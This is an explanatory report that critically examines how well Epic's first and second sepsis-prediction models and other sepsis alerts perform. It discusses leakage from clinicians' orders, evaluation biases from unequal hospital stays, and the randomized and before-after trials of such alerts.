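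| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Only the last row covers warnings that reached clinicians before they had acted. The positive predictive value there is 5 percent, about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis. A patient with such an alert was therefore about as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient in the hospital.

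The strict cutoff affected most cases, because a treatment-related order preceded the formal criteria in 3,193 of the 3,766 septic stays (84.8 percent). In another 345, the first such order came at the same time as the criteria or later, and 228 had none. An alert could most obviously have sped up recognition for these 573 patients, but they are a small minority of the cases used to calculate the 0.47.

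Kamran and colleagues concluded that the model did not help to identify sepsis before clinicians recognized it. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had found that the same model benefited patients. Whether the model benefits patients is a separate question from whether it ranks them correctly.

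The researchers also moved the cutoff to each kind of order in turn.

| Scores counted until the criteria or the first order for | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fluids | 0.61 |
| Antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| A blood culture | 0.53 |
| A lactate test or a blood culture | 0.49 |

The figure for fluids is close to the 0.62 before the criteria were met because, for most patients, the fluid cutoff did not change which scores counted. Doctors ordered fluids in fewer than 30 percent of septic stays, and typically four minutes after the criteria were met. The small difference is therefore not evidence that fluid orders reflect less suspicion of sepsis.

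Discarding the scores after a blood culture order produced the largest fall of any single kind of order. Yet antibiotics were often ordered earlier. A quarter of antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before patients met the criteria, whereas a quarter of culture orders came more than about five hours before. If the fall depended only on how many hours of scores the researchers discarded, antibiotics should probably have produced the larger one. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, in which case that suspicion would improve the scores after a culture order most. However, the two cutoffs affected different patients, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

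### A comparison model without orders

Early prediction is harder than late prediction, even for a model that doesn't use doctors' actions, because the patient is less ill and the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a second logistic regression that used only vital signs, nurses' scores, demographic details and information from past visits, with no orders from the current stay.

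| | Before the criteria | Before the criteria and any sign of treatment | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Model without current orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The AUROC of the comparison model, which did not use clinicians' orders, also fell almost to chance. It fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much more Epic's model lost because it used orders and what followed from them. Each of the four AUROCs has a margin of error of about 0.01 either way, so the true difference could easily be 0.04 or 0.08.

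Suspicion may not account for all of the 0.06, because Epic's model also used laboratory results, which contain information about the body and are scarce before anyone orders tests. A model that relies on these results will lose more at the early cutoff even if it learns nothing from the fact that a doctor ordered them. Conversely, some of the 0.09 may come from suspicion, since a nurse's score can reflect worry about a patient and vital signs can predict what doctors will do next. The comparison is between models with and without orders among their inputs, so it does not fully separate illness from suspicion.

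Before the criteria were met, Epic's product was only 0.02 better than a simple model that had no orders or test results, even though the product could already use many of them (first column of the table).

The researchers tried to account for the shortage of data by dividing the septic patients into five groups by how many laboratory and medication orders they had when treatment began. In all five groups, Epic's model did worse before treatment than before patients met the sepsis criteria, so the shortage cannot be the whole explanation. The difference was smaller in the groups with more orders. The model may have had enough data by then not to need the extra clues, but patients with many orders had probably also been in the hospital longer, which gave the model more chances to flag them.

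### Why an AUROC can fall below one half

The model's AUROC was 0.47, with a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.48. With this many patients, a model that guessed at random would rarely have an AUROC that low. Taken literally, the figure means that the model tended to give slightly higher scores to patients without sepsis. A lack of information would not cause that, so something else must have lowered the figure.

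The most likely cause is the use of each stay's highest score. A patient's highest score tends to rise with the number of scores. Septic patients typically met the criteria five hours after admission, and their first order usually came even earlier. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours. If the researchers counted all the scores from those 86 hours, they compared the highest of a few scores for each septic patient with the highest of a few hundred for each patient without sepsis.

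An extreme example shows the direction of the effect. Suppose the model produces a random number every 20 minutes. A septic patient scored for five hours has 15 numbers, and a patient without sepsis scored for 86 hours has 258. Each of the 273 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that the septic patient has the highest is 15/273, or about 0.055. The AUROC for such pairs is therefore about 0.055, even though the numbers contain no information about either patient.

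The same effect inflates the figure for the whole stay. Septic patients typically remained in the hospital for 268 hours, which gives each 804 random numbers, compared with 258 for a patient without sepsis. The septic patient would have the highest number in about 76 percent of pairs. A model that produced random numbers could therefore score 0.76 on whole stays and 0.055 before the onset of sepsis.

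Real scores change much more slowly than in the example. A patient with a score of 3 at noon will usually have about the same score at 12:20, so the second measurement adds little chance of a new high. The true effect must therefore be far smaller, but a few hundredths would be enough to make a slightly useful model seem worse than guessing.

The researchers cut off the scores of patients with sepsis at the first order for treatment or testing, such as antibiotics or a lactate test. Their description leaves unclear whether they did the same for patients without sepsis, who can also have such orders. The published percentages suggest that they did not. Over the whole stay, a sensitivity of 79 percent means about 2,975 correct alerts, and a positive predictive value of 16 percent then implies about 15,600 false ones. Before any sign of treatment, there were about 750 correct alerts and 14,300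 false ones. Correct alerts fell by three-quarters, while false alerts fell by less than a tenth, a drop small enough that rounding in the percentages could explain it. If the scores of patients without sepsis had also stopped at the first order, false alerts should have fallen noticeably, unless few of those patients had such orders.

On this reading, the model flagged about a fifth of the septic patients in the few hours before anyone acted, and about a fifth of the other patients over three and a half days. These similar shares explain why the AUROC is close to one half. The model could still have given different scores to a septic patient and another patient when each had been in the hospital for four hours.

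Tuttle and colleagues object that an AUROC calculated from different lengths of time for the two groups does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision. In their own study of Epic's second model, the usual method probably had the opposite bias and made the model look better than it was. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so there was little time for false alarms.

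This problem has less effect on the comparison between Epic's model and the model without orders, because unequal stays would lower both AUROCs. The problem would disappear only if the two models' scores varied over time in the same way. The estimate of 0.06 is therefore better evidence of dependence on orders than the 0.47, though it is less striking.

A better test on the same records would compare patients at the same number of hours after admission. For example, researchers could take everyone who had not had any of the four kinds of order by hour four and check whether their scores at that hour distinguished those who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours from those who did not. They could repeat the comparison for each hour of the stay. The results would show how well the model ranks patients while nobody is visibly treating them, without giving either group more chances at a high score.

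### Other hospitals and other definitions

Michigan is a referral center with many complicated patients, and sepsis may be unusually hard to pick out among them. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a 2023 research letter by Lyons and colleagues that supports this. They studied more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. They suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

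The study covered 800,000 encounters but only nine hospitals, which is a small sample for comparing hospitals. Cancer, multiple illnesses and sepsis also tend to be common in the same hospitals, so the study could not easily tell which of them explains the differences. Its results still make it risky to assume that Michigan's figures apply to a small community hospital.

The model also did badly with very different patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it at two county emergency departments in Houston, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and many had low incomes. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition and set the onset of sepsis at the time the organ-failure score rose by two points. Of 145,885 encounters in 2023, 5,433 involved sepsis, and the model alerted in 7,183.

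Only 550 of the septic patients, or 10 percent, had their onset within six hours after an alert. The published sensitivity is higher, at 14.7 percent, because the calculation leaves out 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came at other times. The positive predictive value within six hours was 7.6 percent.

The model performed better over the whole encounter, with a sensitivity of 41 percent and a positive predictive value of 31 percent. A flagged patient was about eight times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. The alerts were evidently informative about who had sepsis, but half of those for septic patients came after onset, and the median lead time was zero.

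Two features of the Houston system complicate these figures. The alert appeared only when a member of staff opened the patient's chart, so its timing depended partly on when somebody looked. The alert was also live throughout the study. Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that it could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the label required, and that those orders could in turn have raised the score. Both effects could have made the alerts look more accurate than they would have if nobody had seen them.

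Wong and colleagues avoided that loop by running the first model silently while its successor produced the alerts. On the same Sepsis-3 label, its AUROC before onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, its positive predictive value was 7 to 14 percent. The model ranked patients respectably at some hospitals, which is evidence against the idea that it was close to useless everywhere before patients met the formal criteria.

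The higher figures are compatible with Kamran's result because they mostly measure performance before a different moment. A model can reach 0.84 before Sepsis-3 onset even if many of its high scores come after a doctor's first order. The patients also differed, since Wong and colleagues included people who went home from the emergency department. At two of the four systems, the typical patient without sepsis stayed only about five hours. Such patients are often easy to recognize as low risk, and they leave before the model has many chances to flag them wrongly.

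Past records cannot show what doctors would have done with an earlier alert, or which patients they would have overlooked without one. Kamran and colleagues found that, in one hospital, Epic's alerts rarely preceded the first order for patients who went on to meet a definition of sepsis. One of the definition's two versions required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose illness nobody suspected could count as a false alarm.

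Wong and colleagues list the antibiotic inputs and the nonclinical label among the possible reasons for the first model's weakness. Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company released the new model in August 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus.

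## Prospective tests of the second Epic Sepsis Model

The second model did much better than the first in independent tests. Three teams published results in 2026, all based on scores that the model had produced in real time in hospitals. In the largest test, the model kept most of its accuracy when researchers excluded every score that came after a clinician's first order. The size of the improvement is harder to establish, because the figures vary greatly depending on which patients and scores an evaluator counts.

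### What Epic changed

Epic replaced the algorithm, the label and the way hospitals prepare the model for use. The first model multiplied each input by a fixed weight. The second combines many small decision trees, a method called gradient boosting. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 38 °C and then whether the creatinine is above 1.5 mg/dL, and assigns a number at the end of each path. Training starts with one tree, adds a second to correct the first one's errors, then a third to correct what remains, and so on. The model's output depends on the sum of all the trees:

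F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

Here x is the patient's record and each f is one tree. An input's effect on the prediction can now vary between patients. For example, a rapid pulse can count for much more in a patient with low blood pressure than in one who is otherwise well.

Epic labeled sepsis cases for the second model with the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the definition "didn't exist when we developed our first sepsis model". The first model's data did end in 2015, the year before Sepsis-3 appeared, although Wong and colleagues date the model's release to 2018.

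Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on company documents. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the design and the inputs, and the hospitals trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Local training lets the model adjust to a hospital's patients and laboratories, but it also fits the model to the doctors' habits, because a Sepsis-3 label depends on which patients they culture and treat. Either effect could account for a higher AUROC after local training.

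It is unclear from published descriptions whether the model still uses antibiotics. STAT reported that Epic was "reducing its reliance" on antibiotic orders, not that it was removing them. Wong and colleagues list antibiotics among the first model's weaknesses and write that the second addressed earlier concerns about method, but they do not list the second model's inputs. Dutta and colleagues list "medication administration" as an input without naming any drugs. They also list procedures, laboratory values and nurses' assessments, so the model still receives some clinician-initiated data whether or not it uses antibiotics.

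The absence of a test can also be informative. At Mass General Brigham, the model processed almost all missing values without filling them in. Boosted trees usually do this by sending patients with a missing value down whichever branch reduces the training error. The model can therefore learn that patients without a lactate result seldom have a sepsis label, even without an input for whether a doctor ordered the test.

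### Accuracy before the first order

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of them. They first counted each patient's scores up to the onset of sepsis. They then repeated the analysis but stopped earlier for septic patients, at the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. Kamran and colleagues had used nearly the same method on the first model, but they also stopped at orders for fluids.

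| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over the first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The model's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. It would have fallen to about 0.5 if the model had only detected these orders. This is evidence against the claim that sepsis models only detect decisions that clinicians have already made. It also makes the question about antibiotics less important, since a drug that a doctor has not yet ordered cannot raise the score.

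The first model ran silently on the same patients. The second had a higher AUROC at every site, both before the onset of sepsis and before the first order, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison favored the second model in two ways. The researchers scored both models against Sepsis-3, which only the second was trained to predict. Staff also saw only the second model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the label required.

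At Michigan, the AUROC before treatment rose even more, from 0.47 for the first model to 0.80 for the second. Only part of this increase can be due to the new model, because the newer study included emergency visits and its typical Michigan patient without sepsis stayed about 17 hours, compared with 86 in the older study.

The lead times also need to be interpreted cautiously. In Oregon, the alert had essentially no lead over the first order for at least a quarter of the flagged patients. For another quarter, it came more than 42 hours before the order, early enough that it may have reflected general frailty.

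Epic's own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, close to the independent results. Epic's figures for the first model had been well above Michigan's, partly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently. For the second model, Epic and the outside researchers used the same definition.

The threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Tuttle and colleagues used 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases at Michigan. At the other three systems, it would have caught more than 60 percent but also raised more false alarms. Each hospital therefore has to choose its own threshold, and a score of 30 does not mean a 30 percent risk.

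### The silent test in Massachusetts

Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to clinicians, so its alerts could not affect the labels. They evaluated it against three definitions of sepsis: Medicare's SEP-1, Sepsis-3 and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event.

They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average positive predictive value as the threshold is lowered to catch more cases. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with sepsis, so AUPRC tends to be higher when sepsis is more common.

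| | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AUPRC, all encounters | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC expected from guessing | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.020 |

The definition of sepsis on which the model performed best depends on the measure. Dutta and colleagues conclude that it performed best on Sepsis-3, where its AUPRC was highest. Its AUROC was highest on SEP-1. SEP-1 also ranks first when each AUPRC is divided by the AUPRC expected from random guessing, which gives ratios of about 13 for SEP-1, 8 for Sepsis-3 and 6 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

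The model was trained on Sepsis-3 but ranks patients better when sepsis is defined by SEP-1. One possible reason is that SEP-1 relies heavily on temperature, pulse and breathing, which the model receives directly. Another is that the researchers dated the onset of SEP-1 sepsis from signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. A doctor may already have ordered cultures and antibiotics by then, so some of the scores counted for SEP-1 may come from patients already under treatment.

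The second row of the table matters more for hospital wards. About 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up nearly three-quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The rest of the 0.89 comes from easier comparisons. Of the patients without sepsis, 70 percent went home from the emergency department and 30 percent stayed. Suppose the model ranks a septic patient above one of those who stayed 77 percent of the time. To reach 0.89 overall, it must rank the septic patient above one who went home with probability q, where

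0.70 × q + 0.30 × 0.77 = 0.89

This gives a q of about 0.94. The model is therefore very good at telling septic patients from people well enough to leave within hours, which doctors are usually good at too, but only moderately good at telling septic patients from other people ill enough to be admitted.

At the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median lead of 3.4 hours. It flagged 21 percent of all encounters, and about one flagged patient in nine had sepsis. No threshold, even one that few patients reached, gave a positive predictive value above 50 percent.

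### The first lactate order

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before a clinician's order. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. The margins of error were about 0.01, so chance cannot explain the drop. Yet in their discussion they report "no significant degradation" under any of the three definitions and contrast this with the first model's fall to 0.47.

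The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded scores after the first order for a blood culture or an intravenous antibiotic. This result is not very informative, because they had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from a culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already excluded nearly all the scores that these cutoffs would remove. The same is largely true of the Adult Sepsis Event, which they dated from a culture, an antibiotic or organ dysfunction. The AUROC did fall slightly for SEP-1, the only definition whose onset did not depend on these actions. For Sepsis-3, only the lactate cutoff really tested the model.

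The main Sepsis-3 analysis stopped at about the time of the first culture or antibiotic, so its AUROC of 0.89 describes how the model performed before those two actions. This agrees with the finding at the four other systems that, before treatment, the model ranked patients well.

The drop at the first lactate order could mean that the model relied on lactate tests and the clinical suspicion that prompted them. But the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the patients had stayed the same and the model had lost useful information, both measures would probably have fallen.

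A difference in which patients were analyzed would explain the pattern better. If the analysis kept only patients for whom a clinician eventually ordered a lactate test, sepsis would have been more common among them, and the patients without sepsis would have been sicker and harder to distinguish from those with it. The same study shows this effect among patients grouped by urgency on arrival.

| Group | Share with Sepsis-3 | AUROC | AUPRC |
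|---|---|---|---|
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The figures before the first lactate order, 0.75 and 0.38, look most like those for the patients who needed immediate care. A weakness of this explanation is that the AUROC did not also fall at the culture cutoff, as it should have if the researchers had selected patients in the same way there.

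In the four-site study, stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC by 0.02 at most. A model that depended heavily on lactate orders should have lost more at some of these hospitals, so the large drop in Massachusetts probably has more to do with how the analysis selected patients or with local testing habits. The researchers could check this by reporting how many patients each cutoff removed and calculating the AUROC before and after the cutoff for the same patients.

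### Scoring a visit or scoring a moment

Tuttle and colleagues tested the model at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, in the Boston area, between August and October 2024. The model ran silently there too, but in its general version, without local training. Their two main results were an AUROC of 0.86 for whole encounters and a much lower 0.62 for predictions made during the stay.

The encounter-level figure uses each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and, for each patient without sepsis, the highest score from the whole stay. The prediction-level figure is an average of AUROCs calculated at each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, with more weight given to hours with more patients. Each hourly AUROC measures how well patients' highest scores from the previous two hours distinguished those whose sepsis began within the next eight hours from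 the rest.

An invented example with six patients shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Patient | Score at hour 4 | Score at hour 12 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | Sepsis at hour 18 |
| B | 35 | 15 | Sepsis at hour 19 |
| C | 2 | (gone) | Home at hour 5 |
| D | 4 | (gone) | Home at hour 6 |
| E | 12 | 18 | Home at hour 30 |
| F | 10 | 17 | Home at hour 40 |

The encounter-level AUROC uses the highest scores for A and B in the eight hours before onset, which are 20 and 15. For C, D, E and F, it uses the highest scores overall, which are 2, 4, 18 and 17. A ranks above all four, and B ranks above C and D but below E and F. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

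A nurse looking at the screen at hour 12 sees only A, B, E and F. A ranks above E and F, but B ranks below them, so two of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The encounter-level figure is higher only because it includes comparisons with C and D, who went home hours earlier.

The two methods also treat the hour-4 scores of A and B differently. With a threshold of 25, both scores set off an alert 14 or 15 hours before the patients developed sepsis. The encounter-level method ignores these alerts because they fall outside the eight-hour window. The prediction-level method counts them as false alarms because no sepsis followed within eight hours. That may understate the model's performance, since it flagged the right two patients, but the nurse would have had to check both of them at hour 4 and would have found no sepsis yet.

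Tufts had many patients like C and D. Where patients without sepsis stay longer, the bias can go the other way, as it probably did in Kamran's test of the first model. Do and colleagues accounted for unequal stays in their Berlin data by pairing each patient without sepsis with a septic patient and cutting off both records the same number of hours after admission. This raised the AUROC based on highest scores. A similar comparison for Epic's second model would show how much unequal stays affect its encounter-level AUROC.

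### Why 0.62 is so much lower than the other results

The other two teams also scored individual predictions, and they found much smaller gaps.

| Health system | Encounter level | Prediction level | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 4 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 4 hours |
| Mass General Brigham, Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
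| Tufts | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |

Local training may explain part of the difference, since only Tufts used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues expect that local training would improve their results. But the general version did about as well as the others at the encounter level, so a lack of local training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The method of averaging probably matters more. The other teams seem to have calculated one AUROC from predictions made at all stages of the stay. This raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis usually begins. At Tufts, 72 percent of cases began within 12 hours. A score based only on time since arrival, starting at 100 for every patient and falling by one point each hour, would do better than chance on such a test. In an hour-by-hour comparison, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because all patients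 who had been in the hospital equally long would have the same score.

The second Epic model gives more high scores early in the stay. At Tufts, 13.6 percent of its predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 percent of later predictions. Some of this difference is justified because patients are at higher risk when they arrive, but it doesn't help a nurse decide which of two patients admitted at the same time to see first.

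The hour-by-hour figure also has weaknesses. A quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed longer than 30 hours, so the average gives much of its weight to later hours, when few cases occur. About 290 of the 1,049 cases began after the first 12 hours, spread over the next three days. A typical eight-hour window in that period has about 30 cases, with fewer towards the end, so the AUROC for each of those hours is uncertain. An average weighted by the number of cases would reflect the early hours more and might be higher.

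The evidence is consistent with the model identifying high-risk patients fairly well near arrival and less well among those who remain in the hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the prediction-level AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Wong and colleagues likewise found that the model performed better in health systems where more sepsis began in the emergency department.

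Hospitals also often mute alerts for a while after one sounds, to spare staff from repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early alert silences later ones just when a patient is about to become septic.

This risk is real, but the figure may exaggerate it. Suppose an alert sounds at 02:00, the hospital mutes it until 10:00, and sepsis begins at 09:00. If an evaluator counts the muted hours as having no alert, the checks between 03:00 and 08:00 are all misses, even though staff received a correct warning at 02:00. The muting would do harm if a nurse had examined the patient after that warning, found nothing wrong, and so needed a second alert, but not if the nurse had called a doctor.

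Without muting, staff would have to check many patients for each case of sepsis. In the four-site study, between 24 and 69 predictions reached the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Over the whole hospitalization, the number was between 4 and 8. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer horizon may suit decisions about the entire stay, such as whether to put a patient on a sepsis watchlist. The four-hour figures are more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act immediately.

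### Septic patients the tests leave out

All these tests use labels that require a clinician to suspect infection or treat it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results exclude any sepsis that doctors never treated. Their finding therefore shows that the model can identify patients before clinicians act, but not that it can identify those clinicians would never have treated. A model that uses pulse and temperature to predict whom doctors will treat can score well on predictions made before the first order and still miss every septic patient the doctors miss.

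Some of the model's false alarms may be patients with untreated sepsis. At MetroHealth, four in five of the flagged visits had no sepsis label. If one in 20 of the patients without a label had untreated sepsis, the true positive predictive value would be about 24 percent instead of 20. The records do not show whether the proportion is one in 20 or zero.

The four-site study also excluded patients who were labeled septic within the first hour but had no complete blood count by then. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in that hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much, so these patients had no usable score. They made up 9.8 percent of septic encounters at Emory, 15.4 percent in Oregon, 20.0 percent at MetroHealth and 30.1 percent at Michigan, or about 1,700 encounters in total.

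If these patients counted as missed, the model's sensitivity would fall from 60 percent to between 42 percent (at Michigan) and 54 percent (at Emory). Many of them were probably so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need a warning, so excluding them may hide few cases where an alert would have helped. But a model meant to alert clinicians still depends on them to act first, because someone has to order a blood count and a laboratory has to process it quickly.

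Ordering a blood count can also be a weak sign of suspicion. Doctors order the test for many reasons, but usually not for a patient with a sprained ankle. The cutoff at the first order for an antibiotic, lactate or culture would not remove scores influenced by an earlier decision to order a blood count, or by a nurse who had begun to check on the patient more often.

Researchers could move the cutoff to the first unscheduled blood test or the first note of concern, but this would also discard many scores from times when nobody suspected sepsis. They could instead keep those scores and train a second model only on the timing of tests and nursing observations before the first tracked order, without any results. If the second model's AUROC came close to the Epic model's, much of the Epic model's remaining accuracy could come from staff behavior. If it was much lower, the Epic model would have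 to be using information about the patients themselves.

The live alerts at Wong's four sites may also have changed which patients counted as septic. Wong and colleagues note that the overall sepsis rate did not change significantly after the new model replaced an older alert, and that nothing else in the workflow changed. This is only partly reassuring, because alerts could lead doctors to culture different patients without changing how many they culture. The two silent tests are more reassuring. Their encounter-level AUROCs for Sepsis-3, 0.89 and 0.86, were within the range at the four live sites, so live alerts are unlikely to explain most of the model's accuracy there.

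*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers 101,138 encounters in one health system. The rates of antibiotic use and recorded sepsis were both lower in the four months after clinicians began to see Epic's scores than in the preceding 14 months.

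## Trials and hospital deployments

To find out whether a sepsis alert leads to earlier treatment or better outcomes, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians saw alerts with patients whose clinicians did not. A poorly chosen comparison group can make a useless alert appear to save lives. Lower rates of antibiotic use and recorded sepsis after an alert goes live do not show whether patients fared better, and neither do accuracy studies. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's model, Sepsis Watch, on 205,005 emergency encounters in another health system and found excellent AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. These measure how well the model ranked past patients, not whether doctors who saw the scores would have treated anyone sooner.

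### Randomized trials

Assigning patients at random is the safest way to form comparison groups. A computer did this for 142 patients in a trial that ran from December 2016 to February 2017 in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. For 75 patients, staff had only the hospital's existing rule-based sepsis detector. For the other 67, a machine-learning model from the company Dascena also ran every hour, and a score above 80 led to a phone call to the charge nurse. The model needed only age and vital signs but used some laboratory results when they were available.

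Six of the 67 patients (9 percent) died in hospital, compared with 16 of the 75 in the other group (21 percent). The 67 patients also had a shorter average stay, 10.3 days compared with 13.0, and received antibiotics an average of 2.8 hours earlier.

Reducing the death rate by more than half with a phone call would be a remarkable effect, and the trial was too small to establish it. The researchers, two of whom worked for Dascena, used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. A conventional two-sided test roughly doubles the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. The p-value would rise from 0.018 to about 0.036 for deaths, and from 0.042 to about 0.084 for length of stay, which would put the second result above the usual limit of 0.05. With two more deaths among the 67 patients, even the one-sided p-value for mortality would have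 exceeded that limit.

Based on the published percentages, eight patients with a billing code for sepsis died in the control group and three in the experimental group. The same numbers died among patients without the code, so half of the difference in deaths arose among people with no recorded sepsis. The alert may have prevented sepsis in some of them, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because both groups were small.

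*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a second small randomized study, a single-center quality improvement project that used Epic's sepsis score. Patients whose care included the score spent more days alive and out of hospital over 28 days. Two earlier trials of simpler, rule-based alerts in intensive care found no such benefits, and clinicians seldom used the tool in one of them.

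The SCREEN trial was far larger, covering 60,055 admissions to wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It tested a simple rule in which an alert fired when a patient had two of the three qSOFA signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure, altered alertness) within 12 hours. The software ran on every ward from the start with its alerts hidden from clinicians. Researchers then made the alerts visible in one group of wards after another, in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. The table uses figures from Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials.

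| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Emergency "code blue" call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| New *C. difficile* infection, a complication of antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |

The raw death rates are practically identical, yet the adjusted ratio means a 15 percent lower risk of death with visible alerts (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent). This can happen because a stepped wedge puts most of the hidden alerts early in the trial and most of the visible ones late. In an invented trial, suppose that visible alerts prevent a fifth of deaths but patients become sicker halfway through:

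| | Alerts hidden | Alerts visible |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 220 deaths among 8,000 (2.75%) | 44 deaths among 2,000 (2.2%) |
| Second half | 80 deaths among 2,000 (4.0%) | 256 deaths among 8,000 (3.2%) |
| Total | 300 among 10,000 (3.0%) | 300 among 10,000 (3.0%) |

Comparing patients within each half shows a real benefit that the totals obscure. SCREEN's patients did change in this way. COVID-19 was the diagnosis at admission for 11.8 percent of patients in the visible group and 5.2 percent in the hidden group, and more of the visible group had weakened immune systems, so there was good reason to adjust. But all of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment, and if the statistical model overestimated the pandemic's effect on later mortality, it would also overestimate how many lives the alerts saved. The researchers excluded periods when hospitals had turned wards over to COVID-19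 care.

SCREEN counted deaths among everyone admitted to the wards, whether or not anybody labelled them septic. This is a major strength, because an alert cannot improve that figure by changing who receives a diagnosis. The increases in dialysis and *C. difficile* infections are also a reason for trials to follow patients without sepsis, who suffer most of the harm from unnecessary treatment.

### Before and after an alert

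Most hospitals cannot run a trial on this scale, so they compare patients before and after they turn on an alert. Boussina and colleagues did this with COMPOSER, a neural network that alerted nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health from December 2022. COMPOSER makes no prediction for patients who are too unlike those in its training data. This reduces false alarms, and nurses received only about 235 alerts a month.

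Among patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, 10.3 percent died in hospital in the 705 days before the launch and 9.5 percent in the 145 days after it. The headline reduction of 1.9 percentage points compares the later figure with a prediction from a statistical model of earlier trends, which put mortality without the alert at 11.4 percent, with a margin of error from 9.8 to 13.0. More than half of the reported reduction is therefore a predicted rise that did not occur. The fall was statistically significant at one hospital but not at the other.

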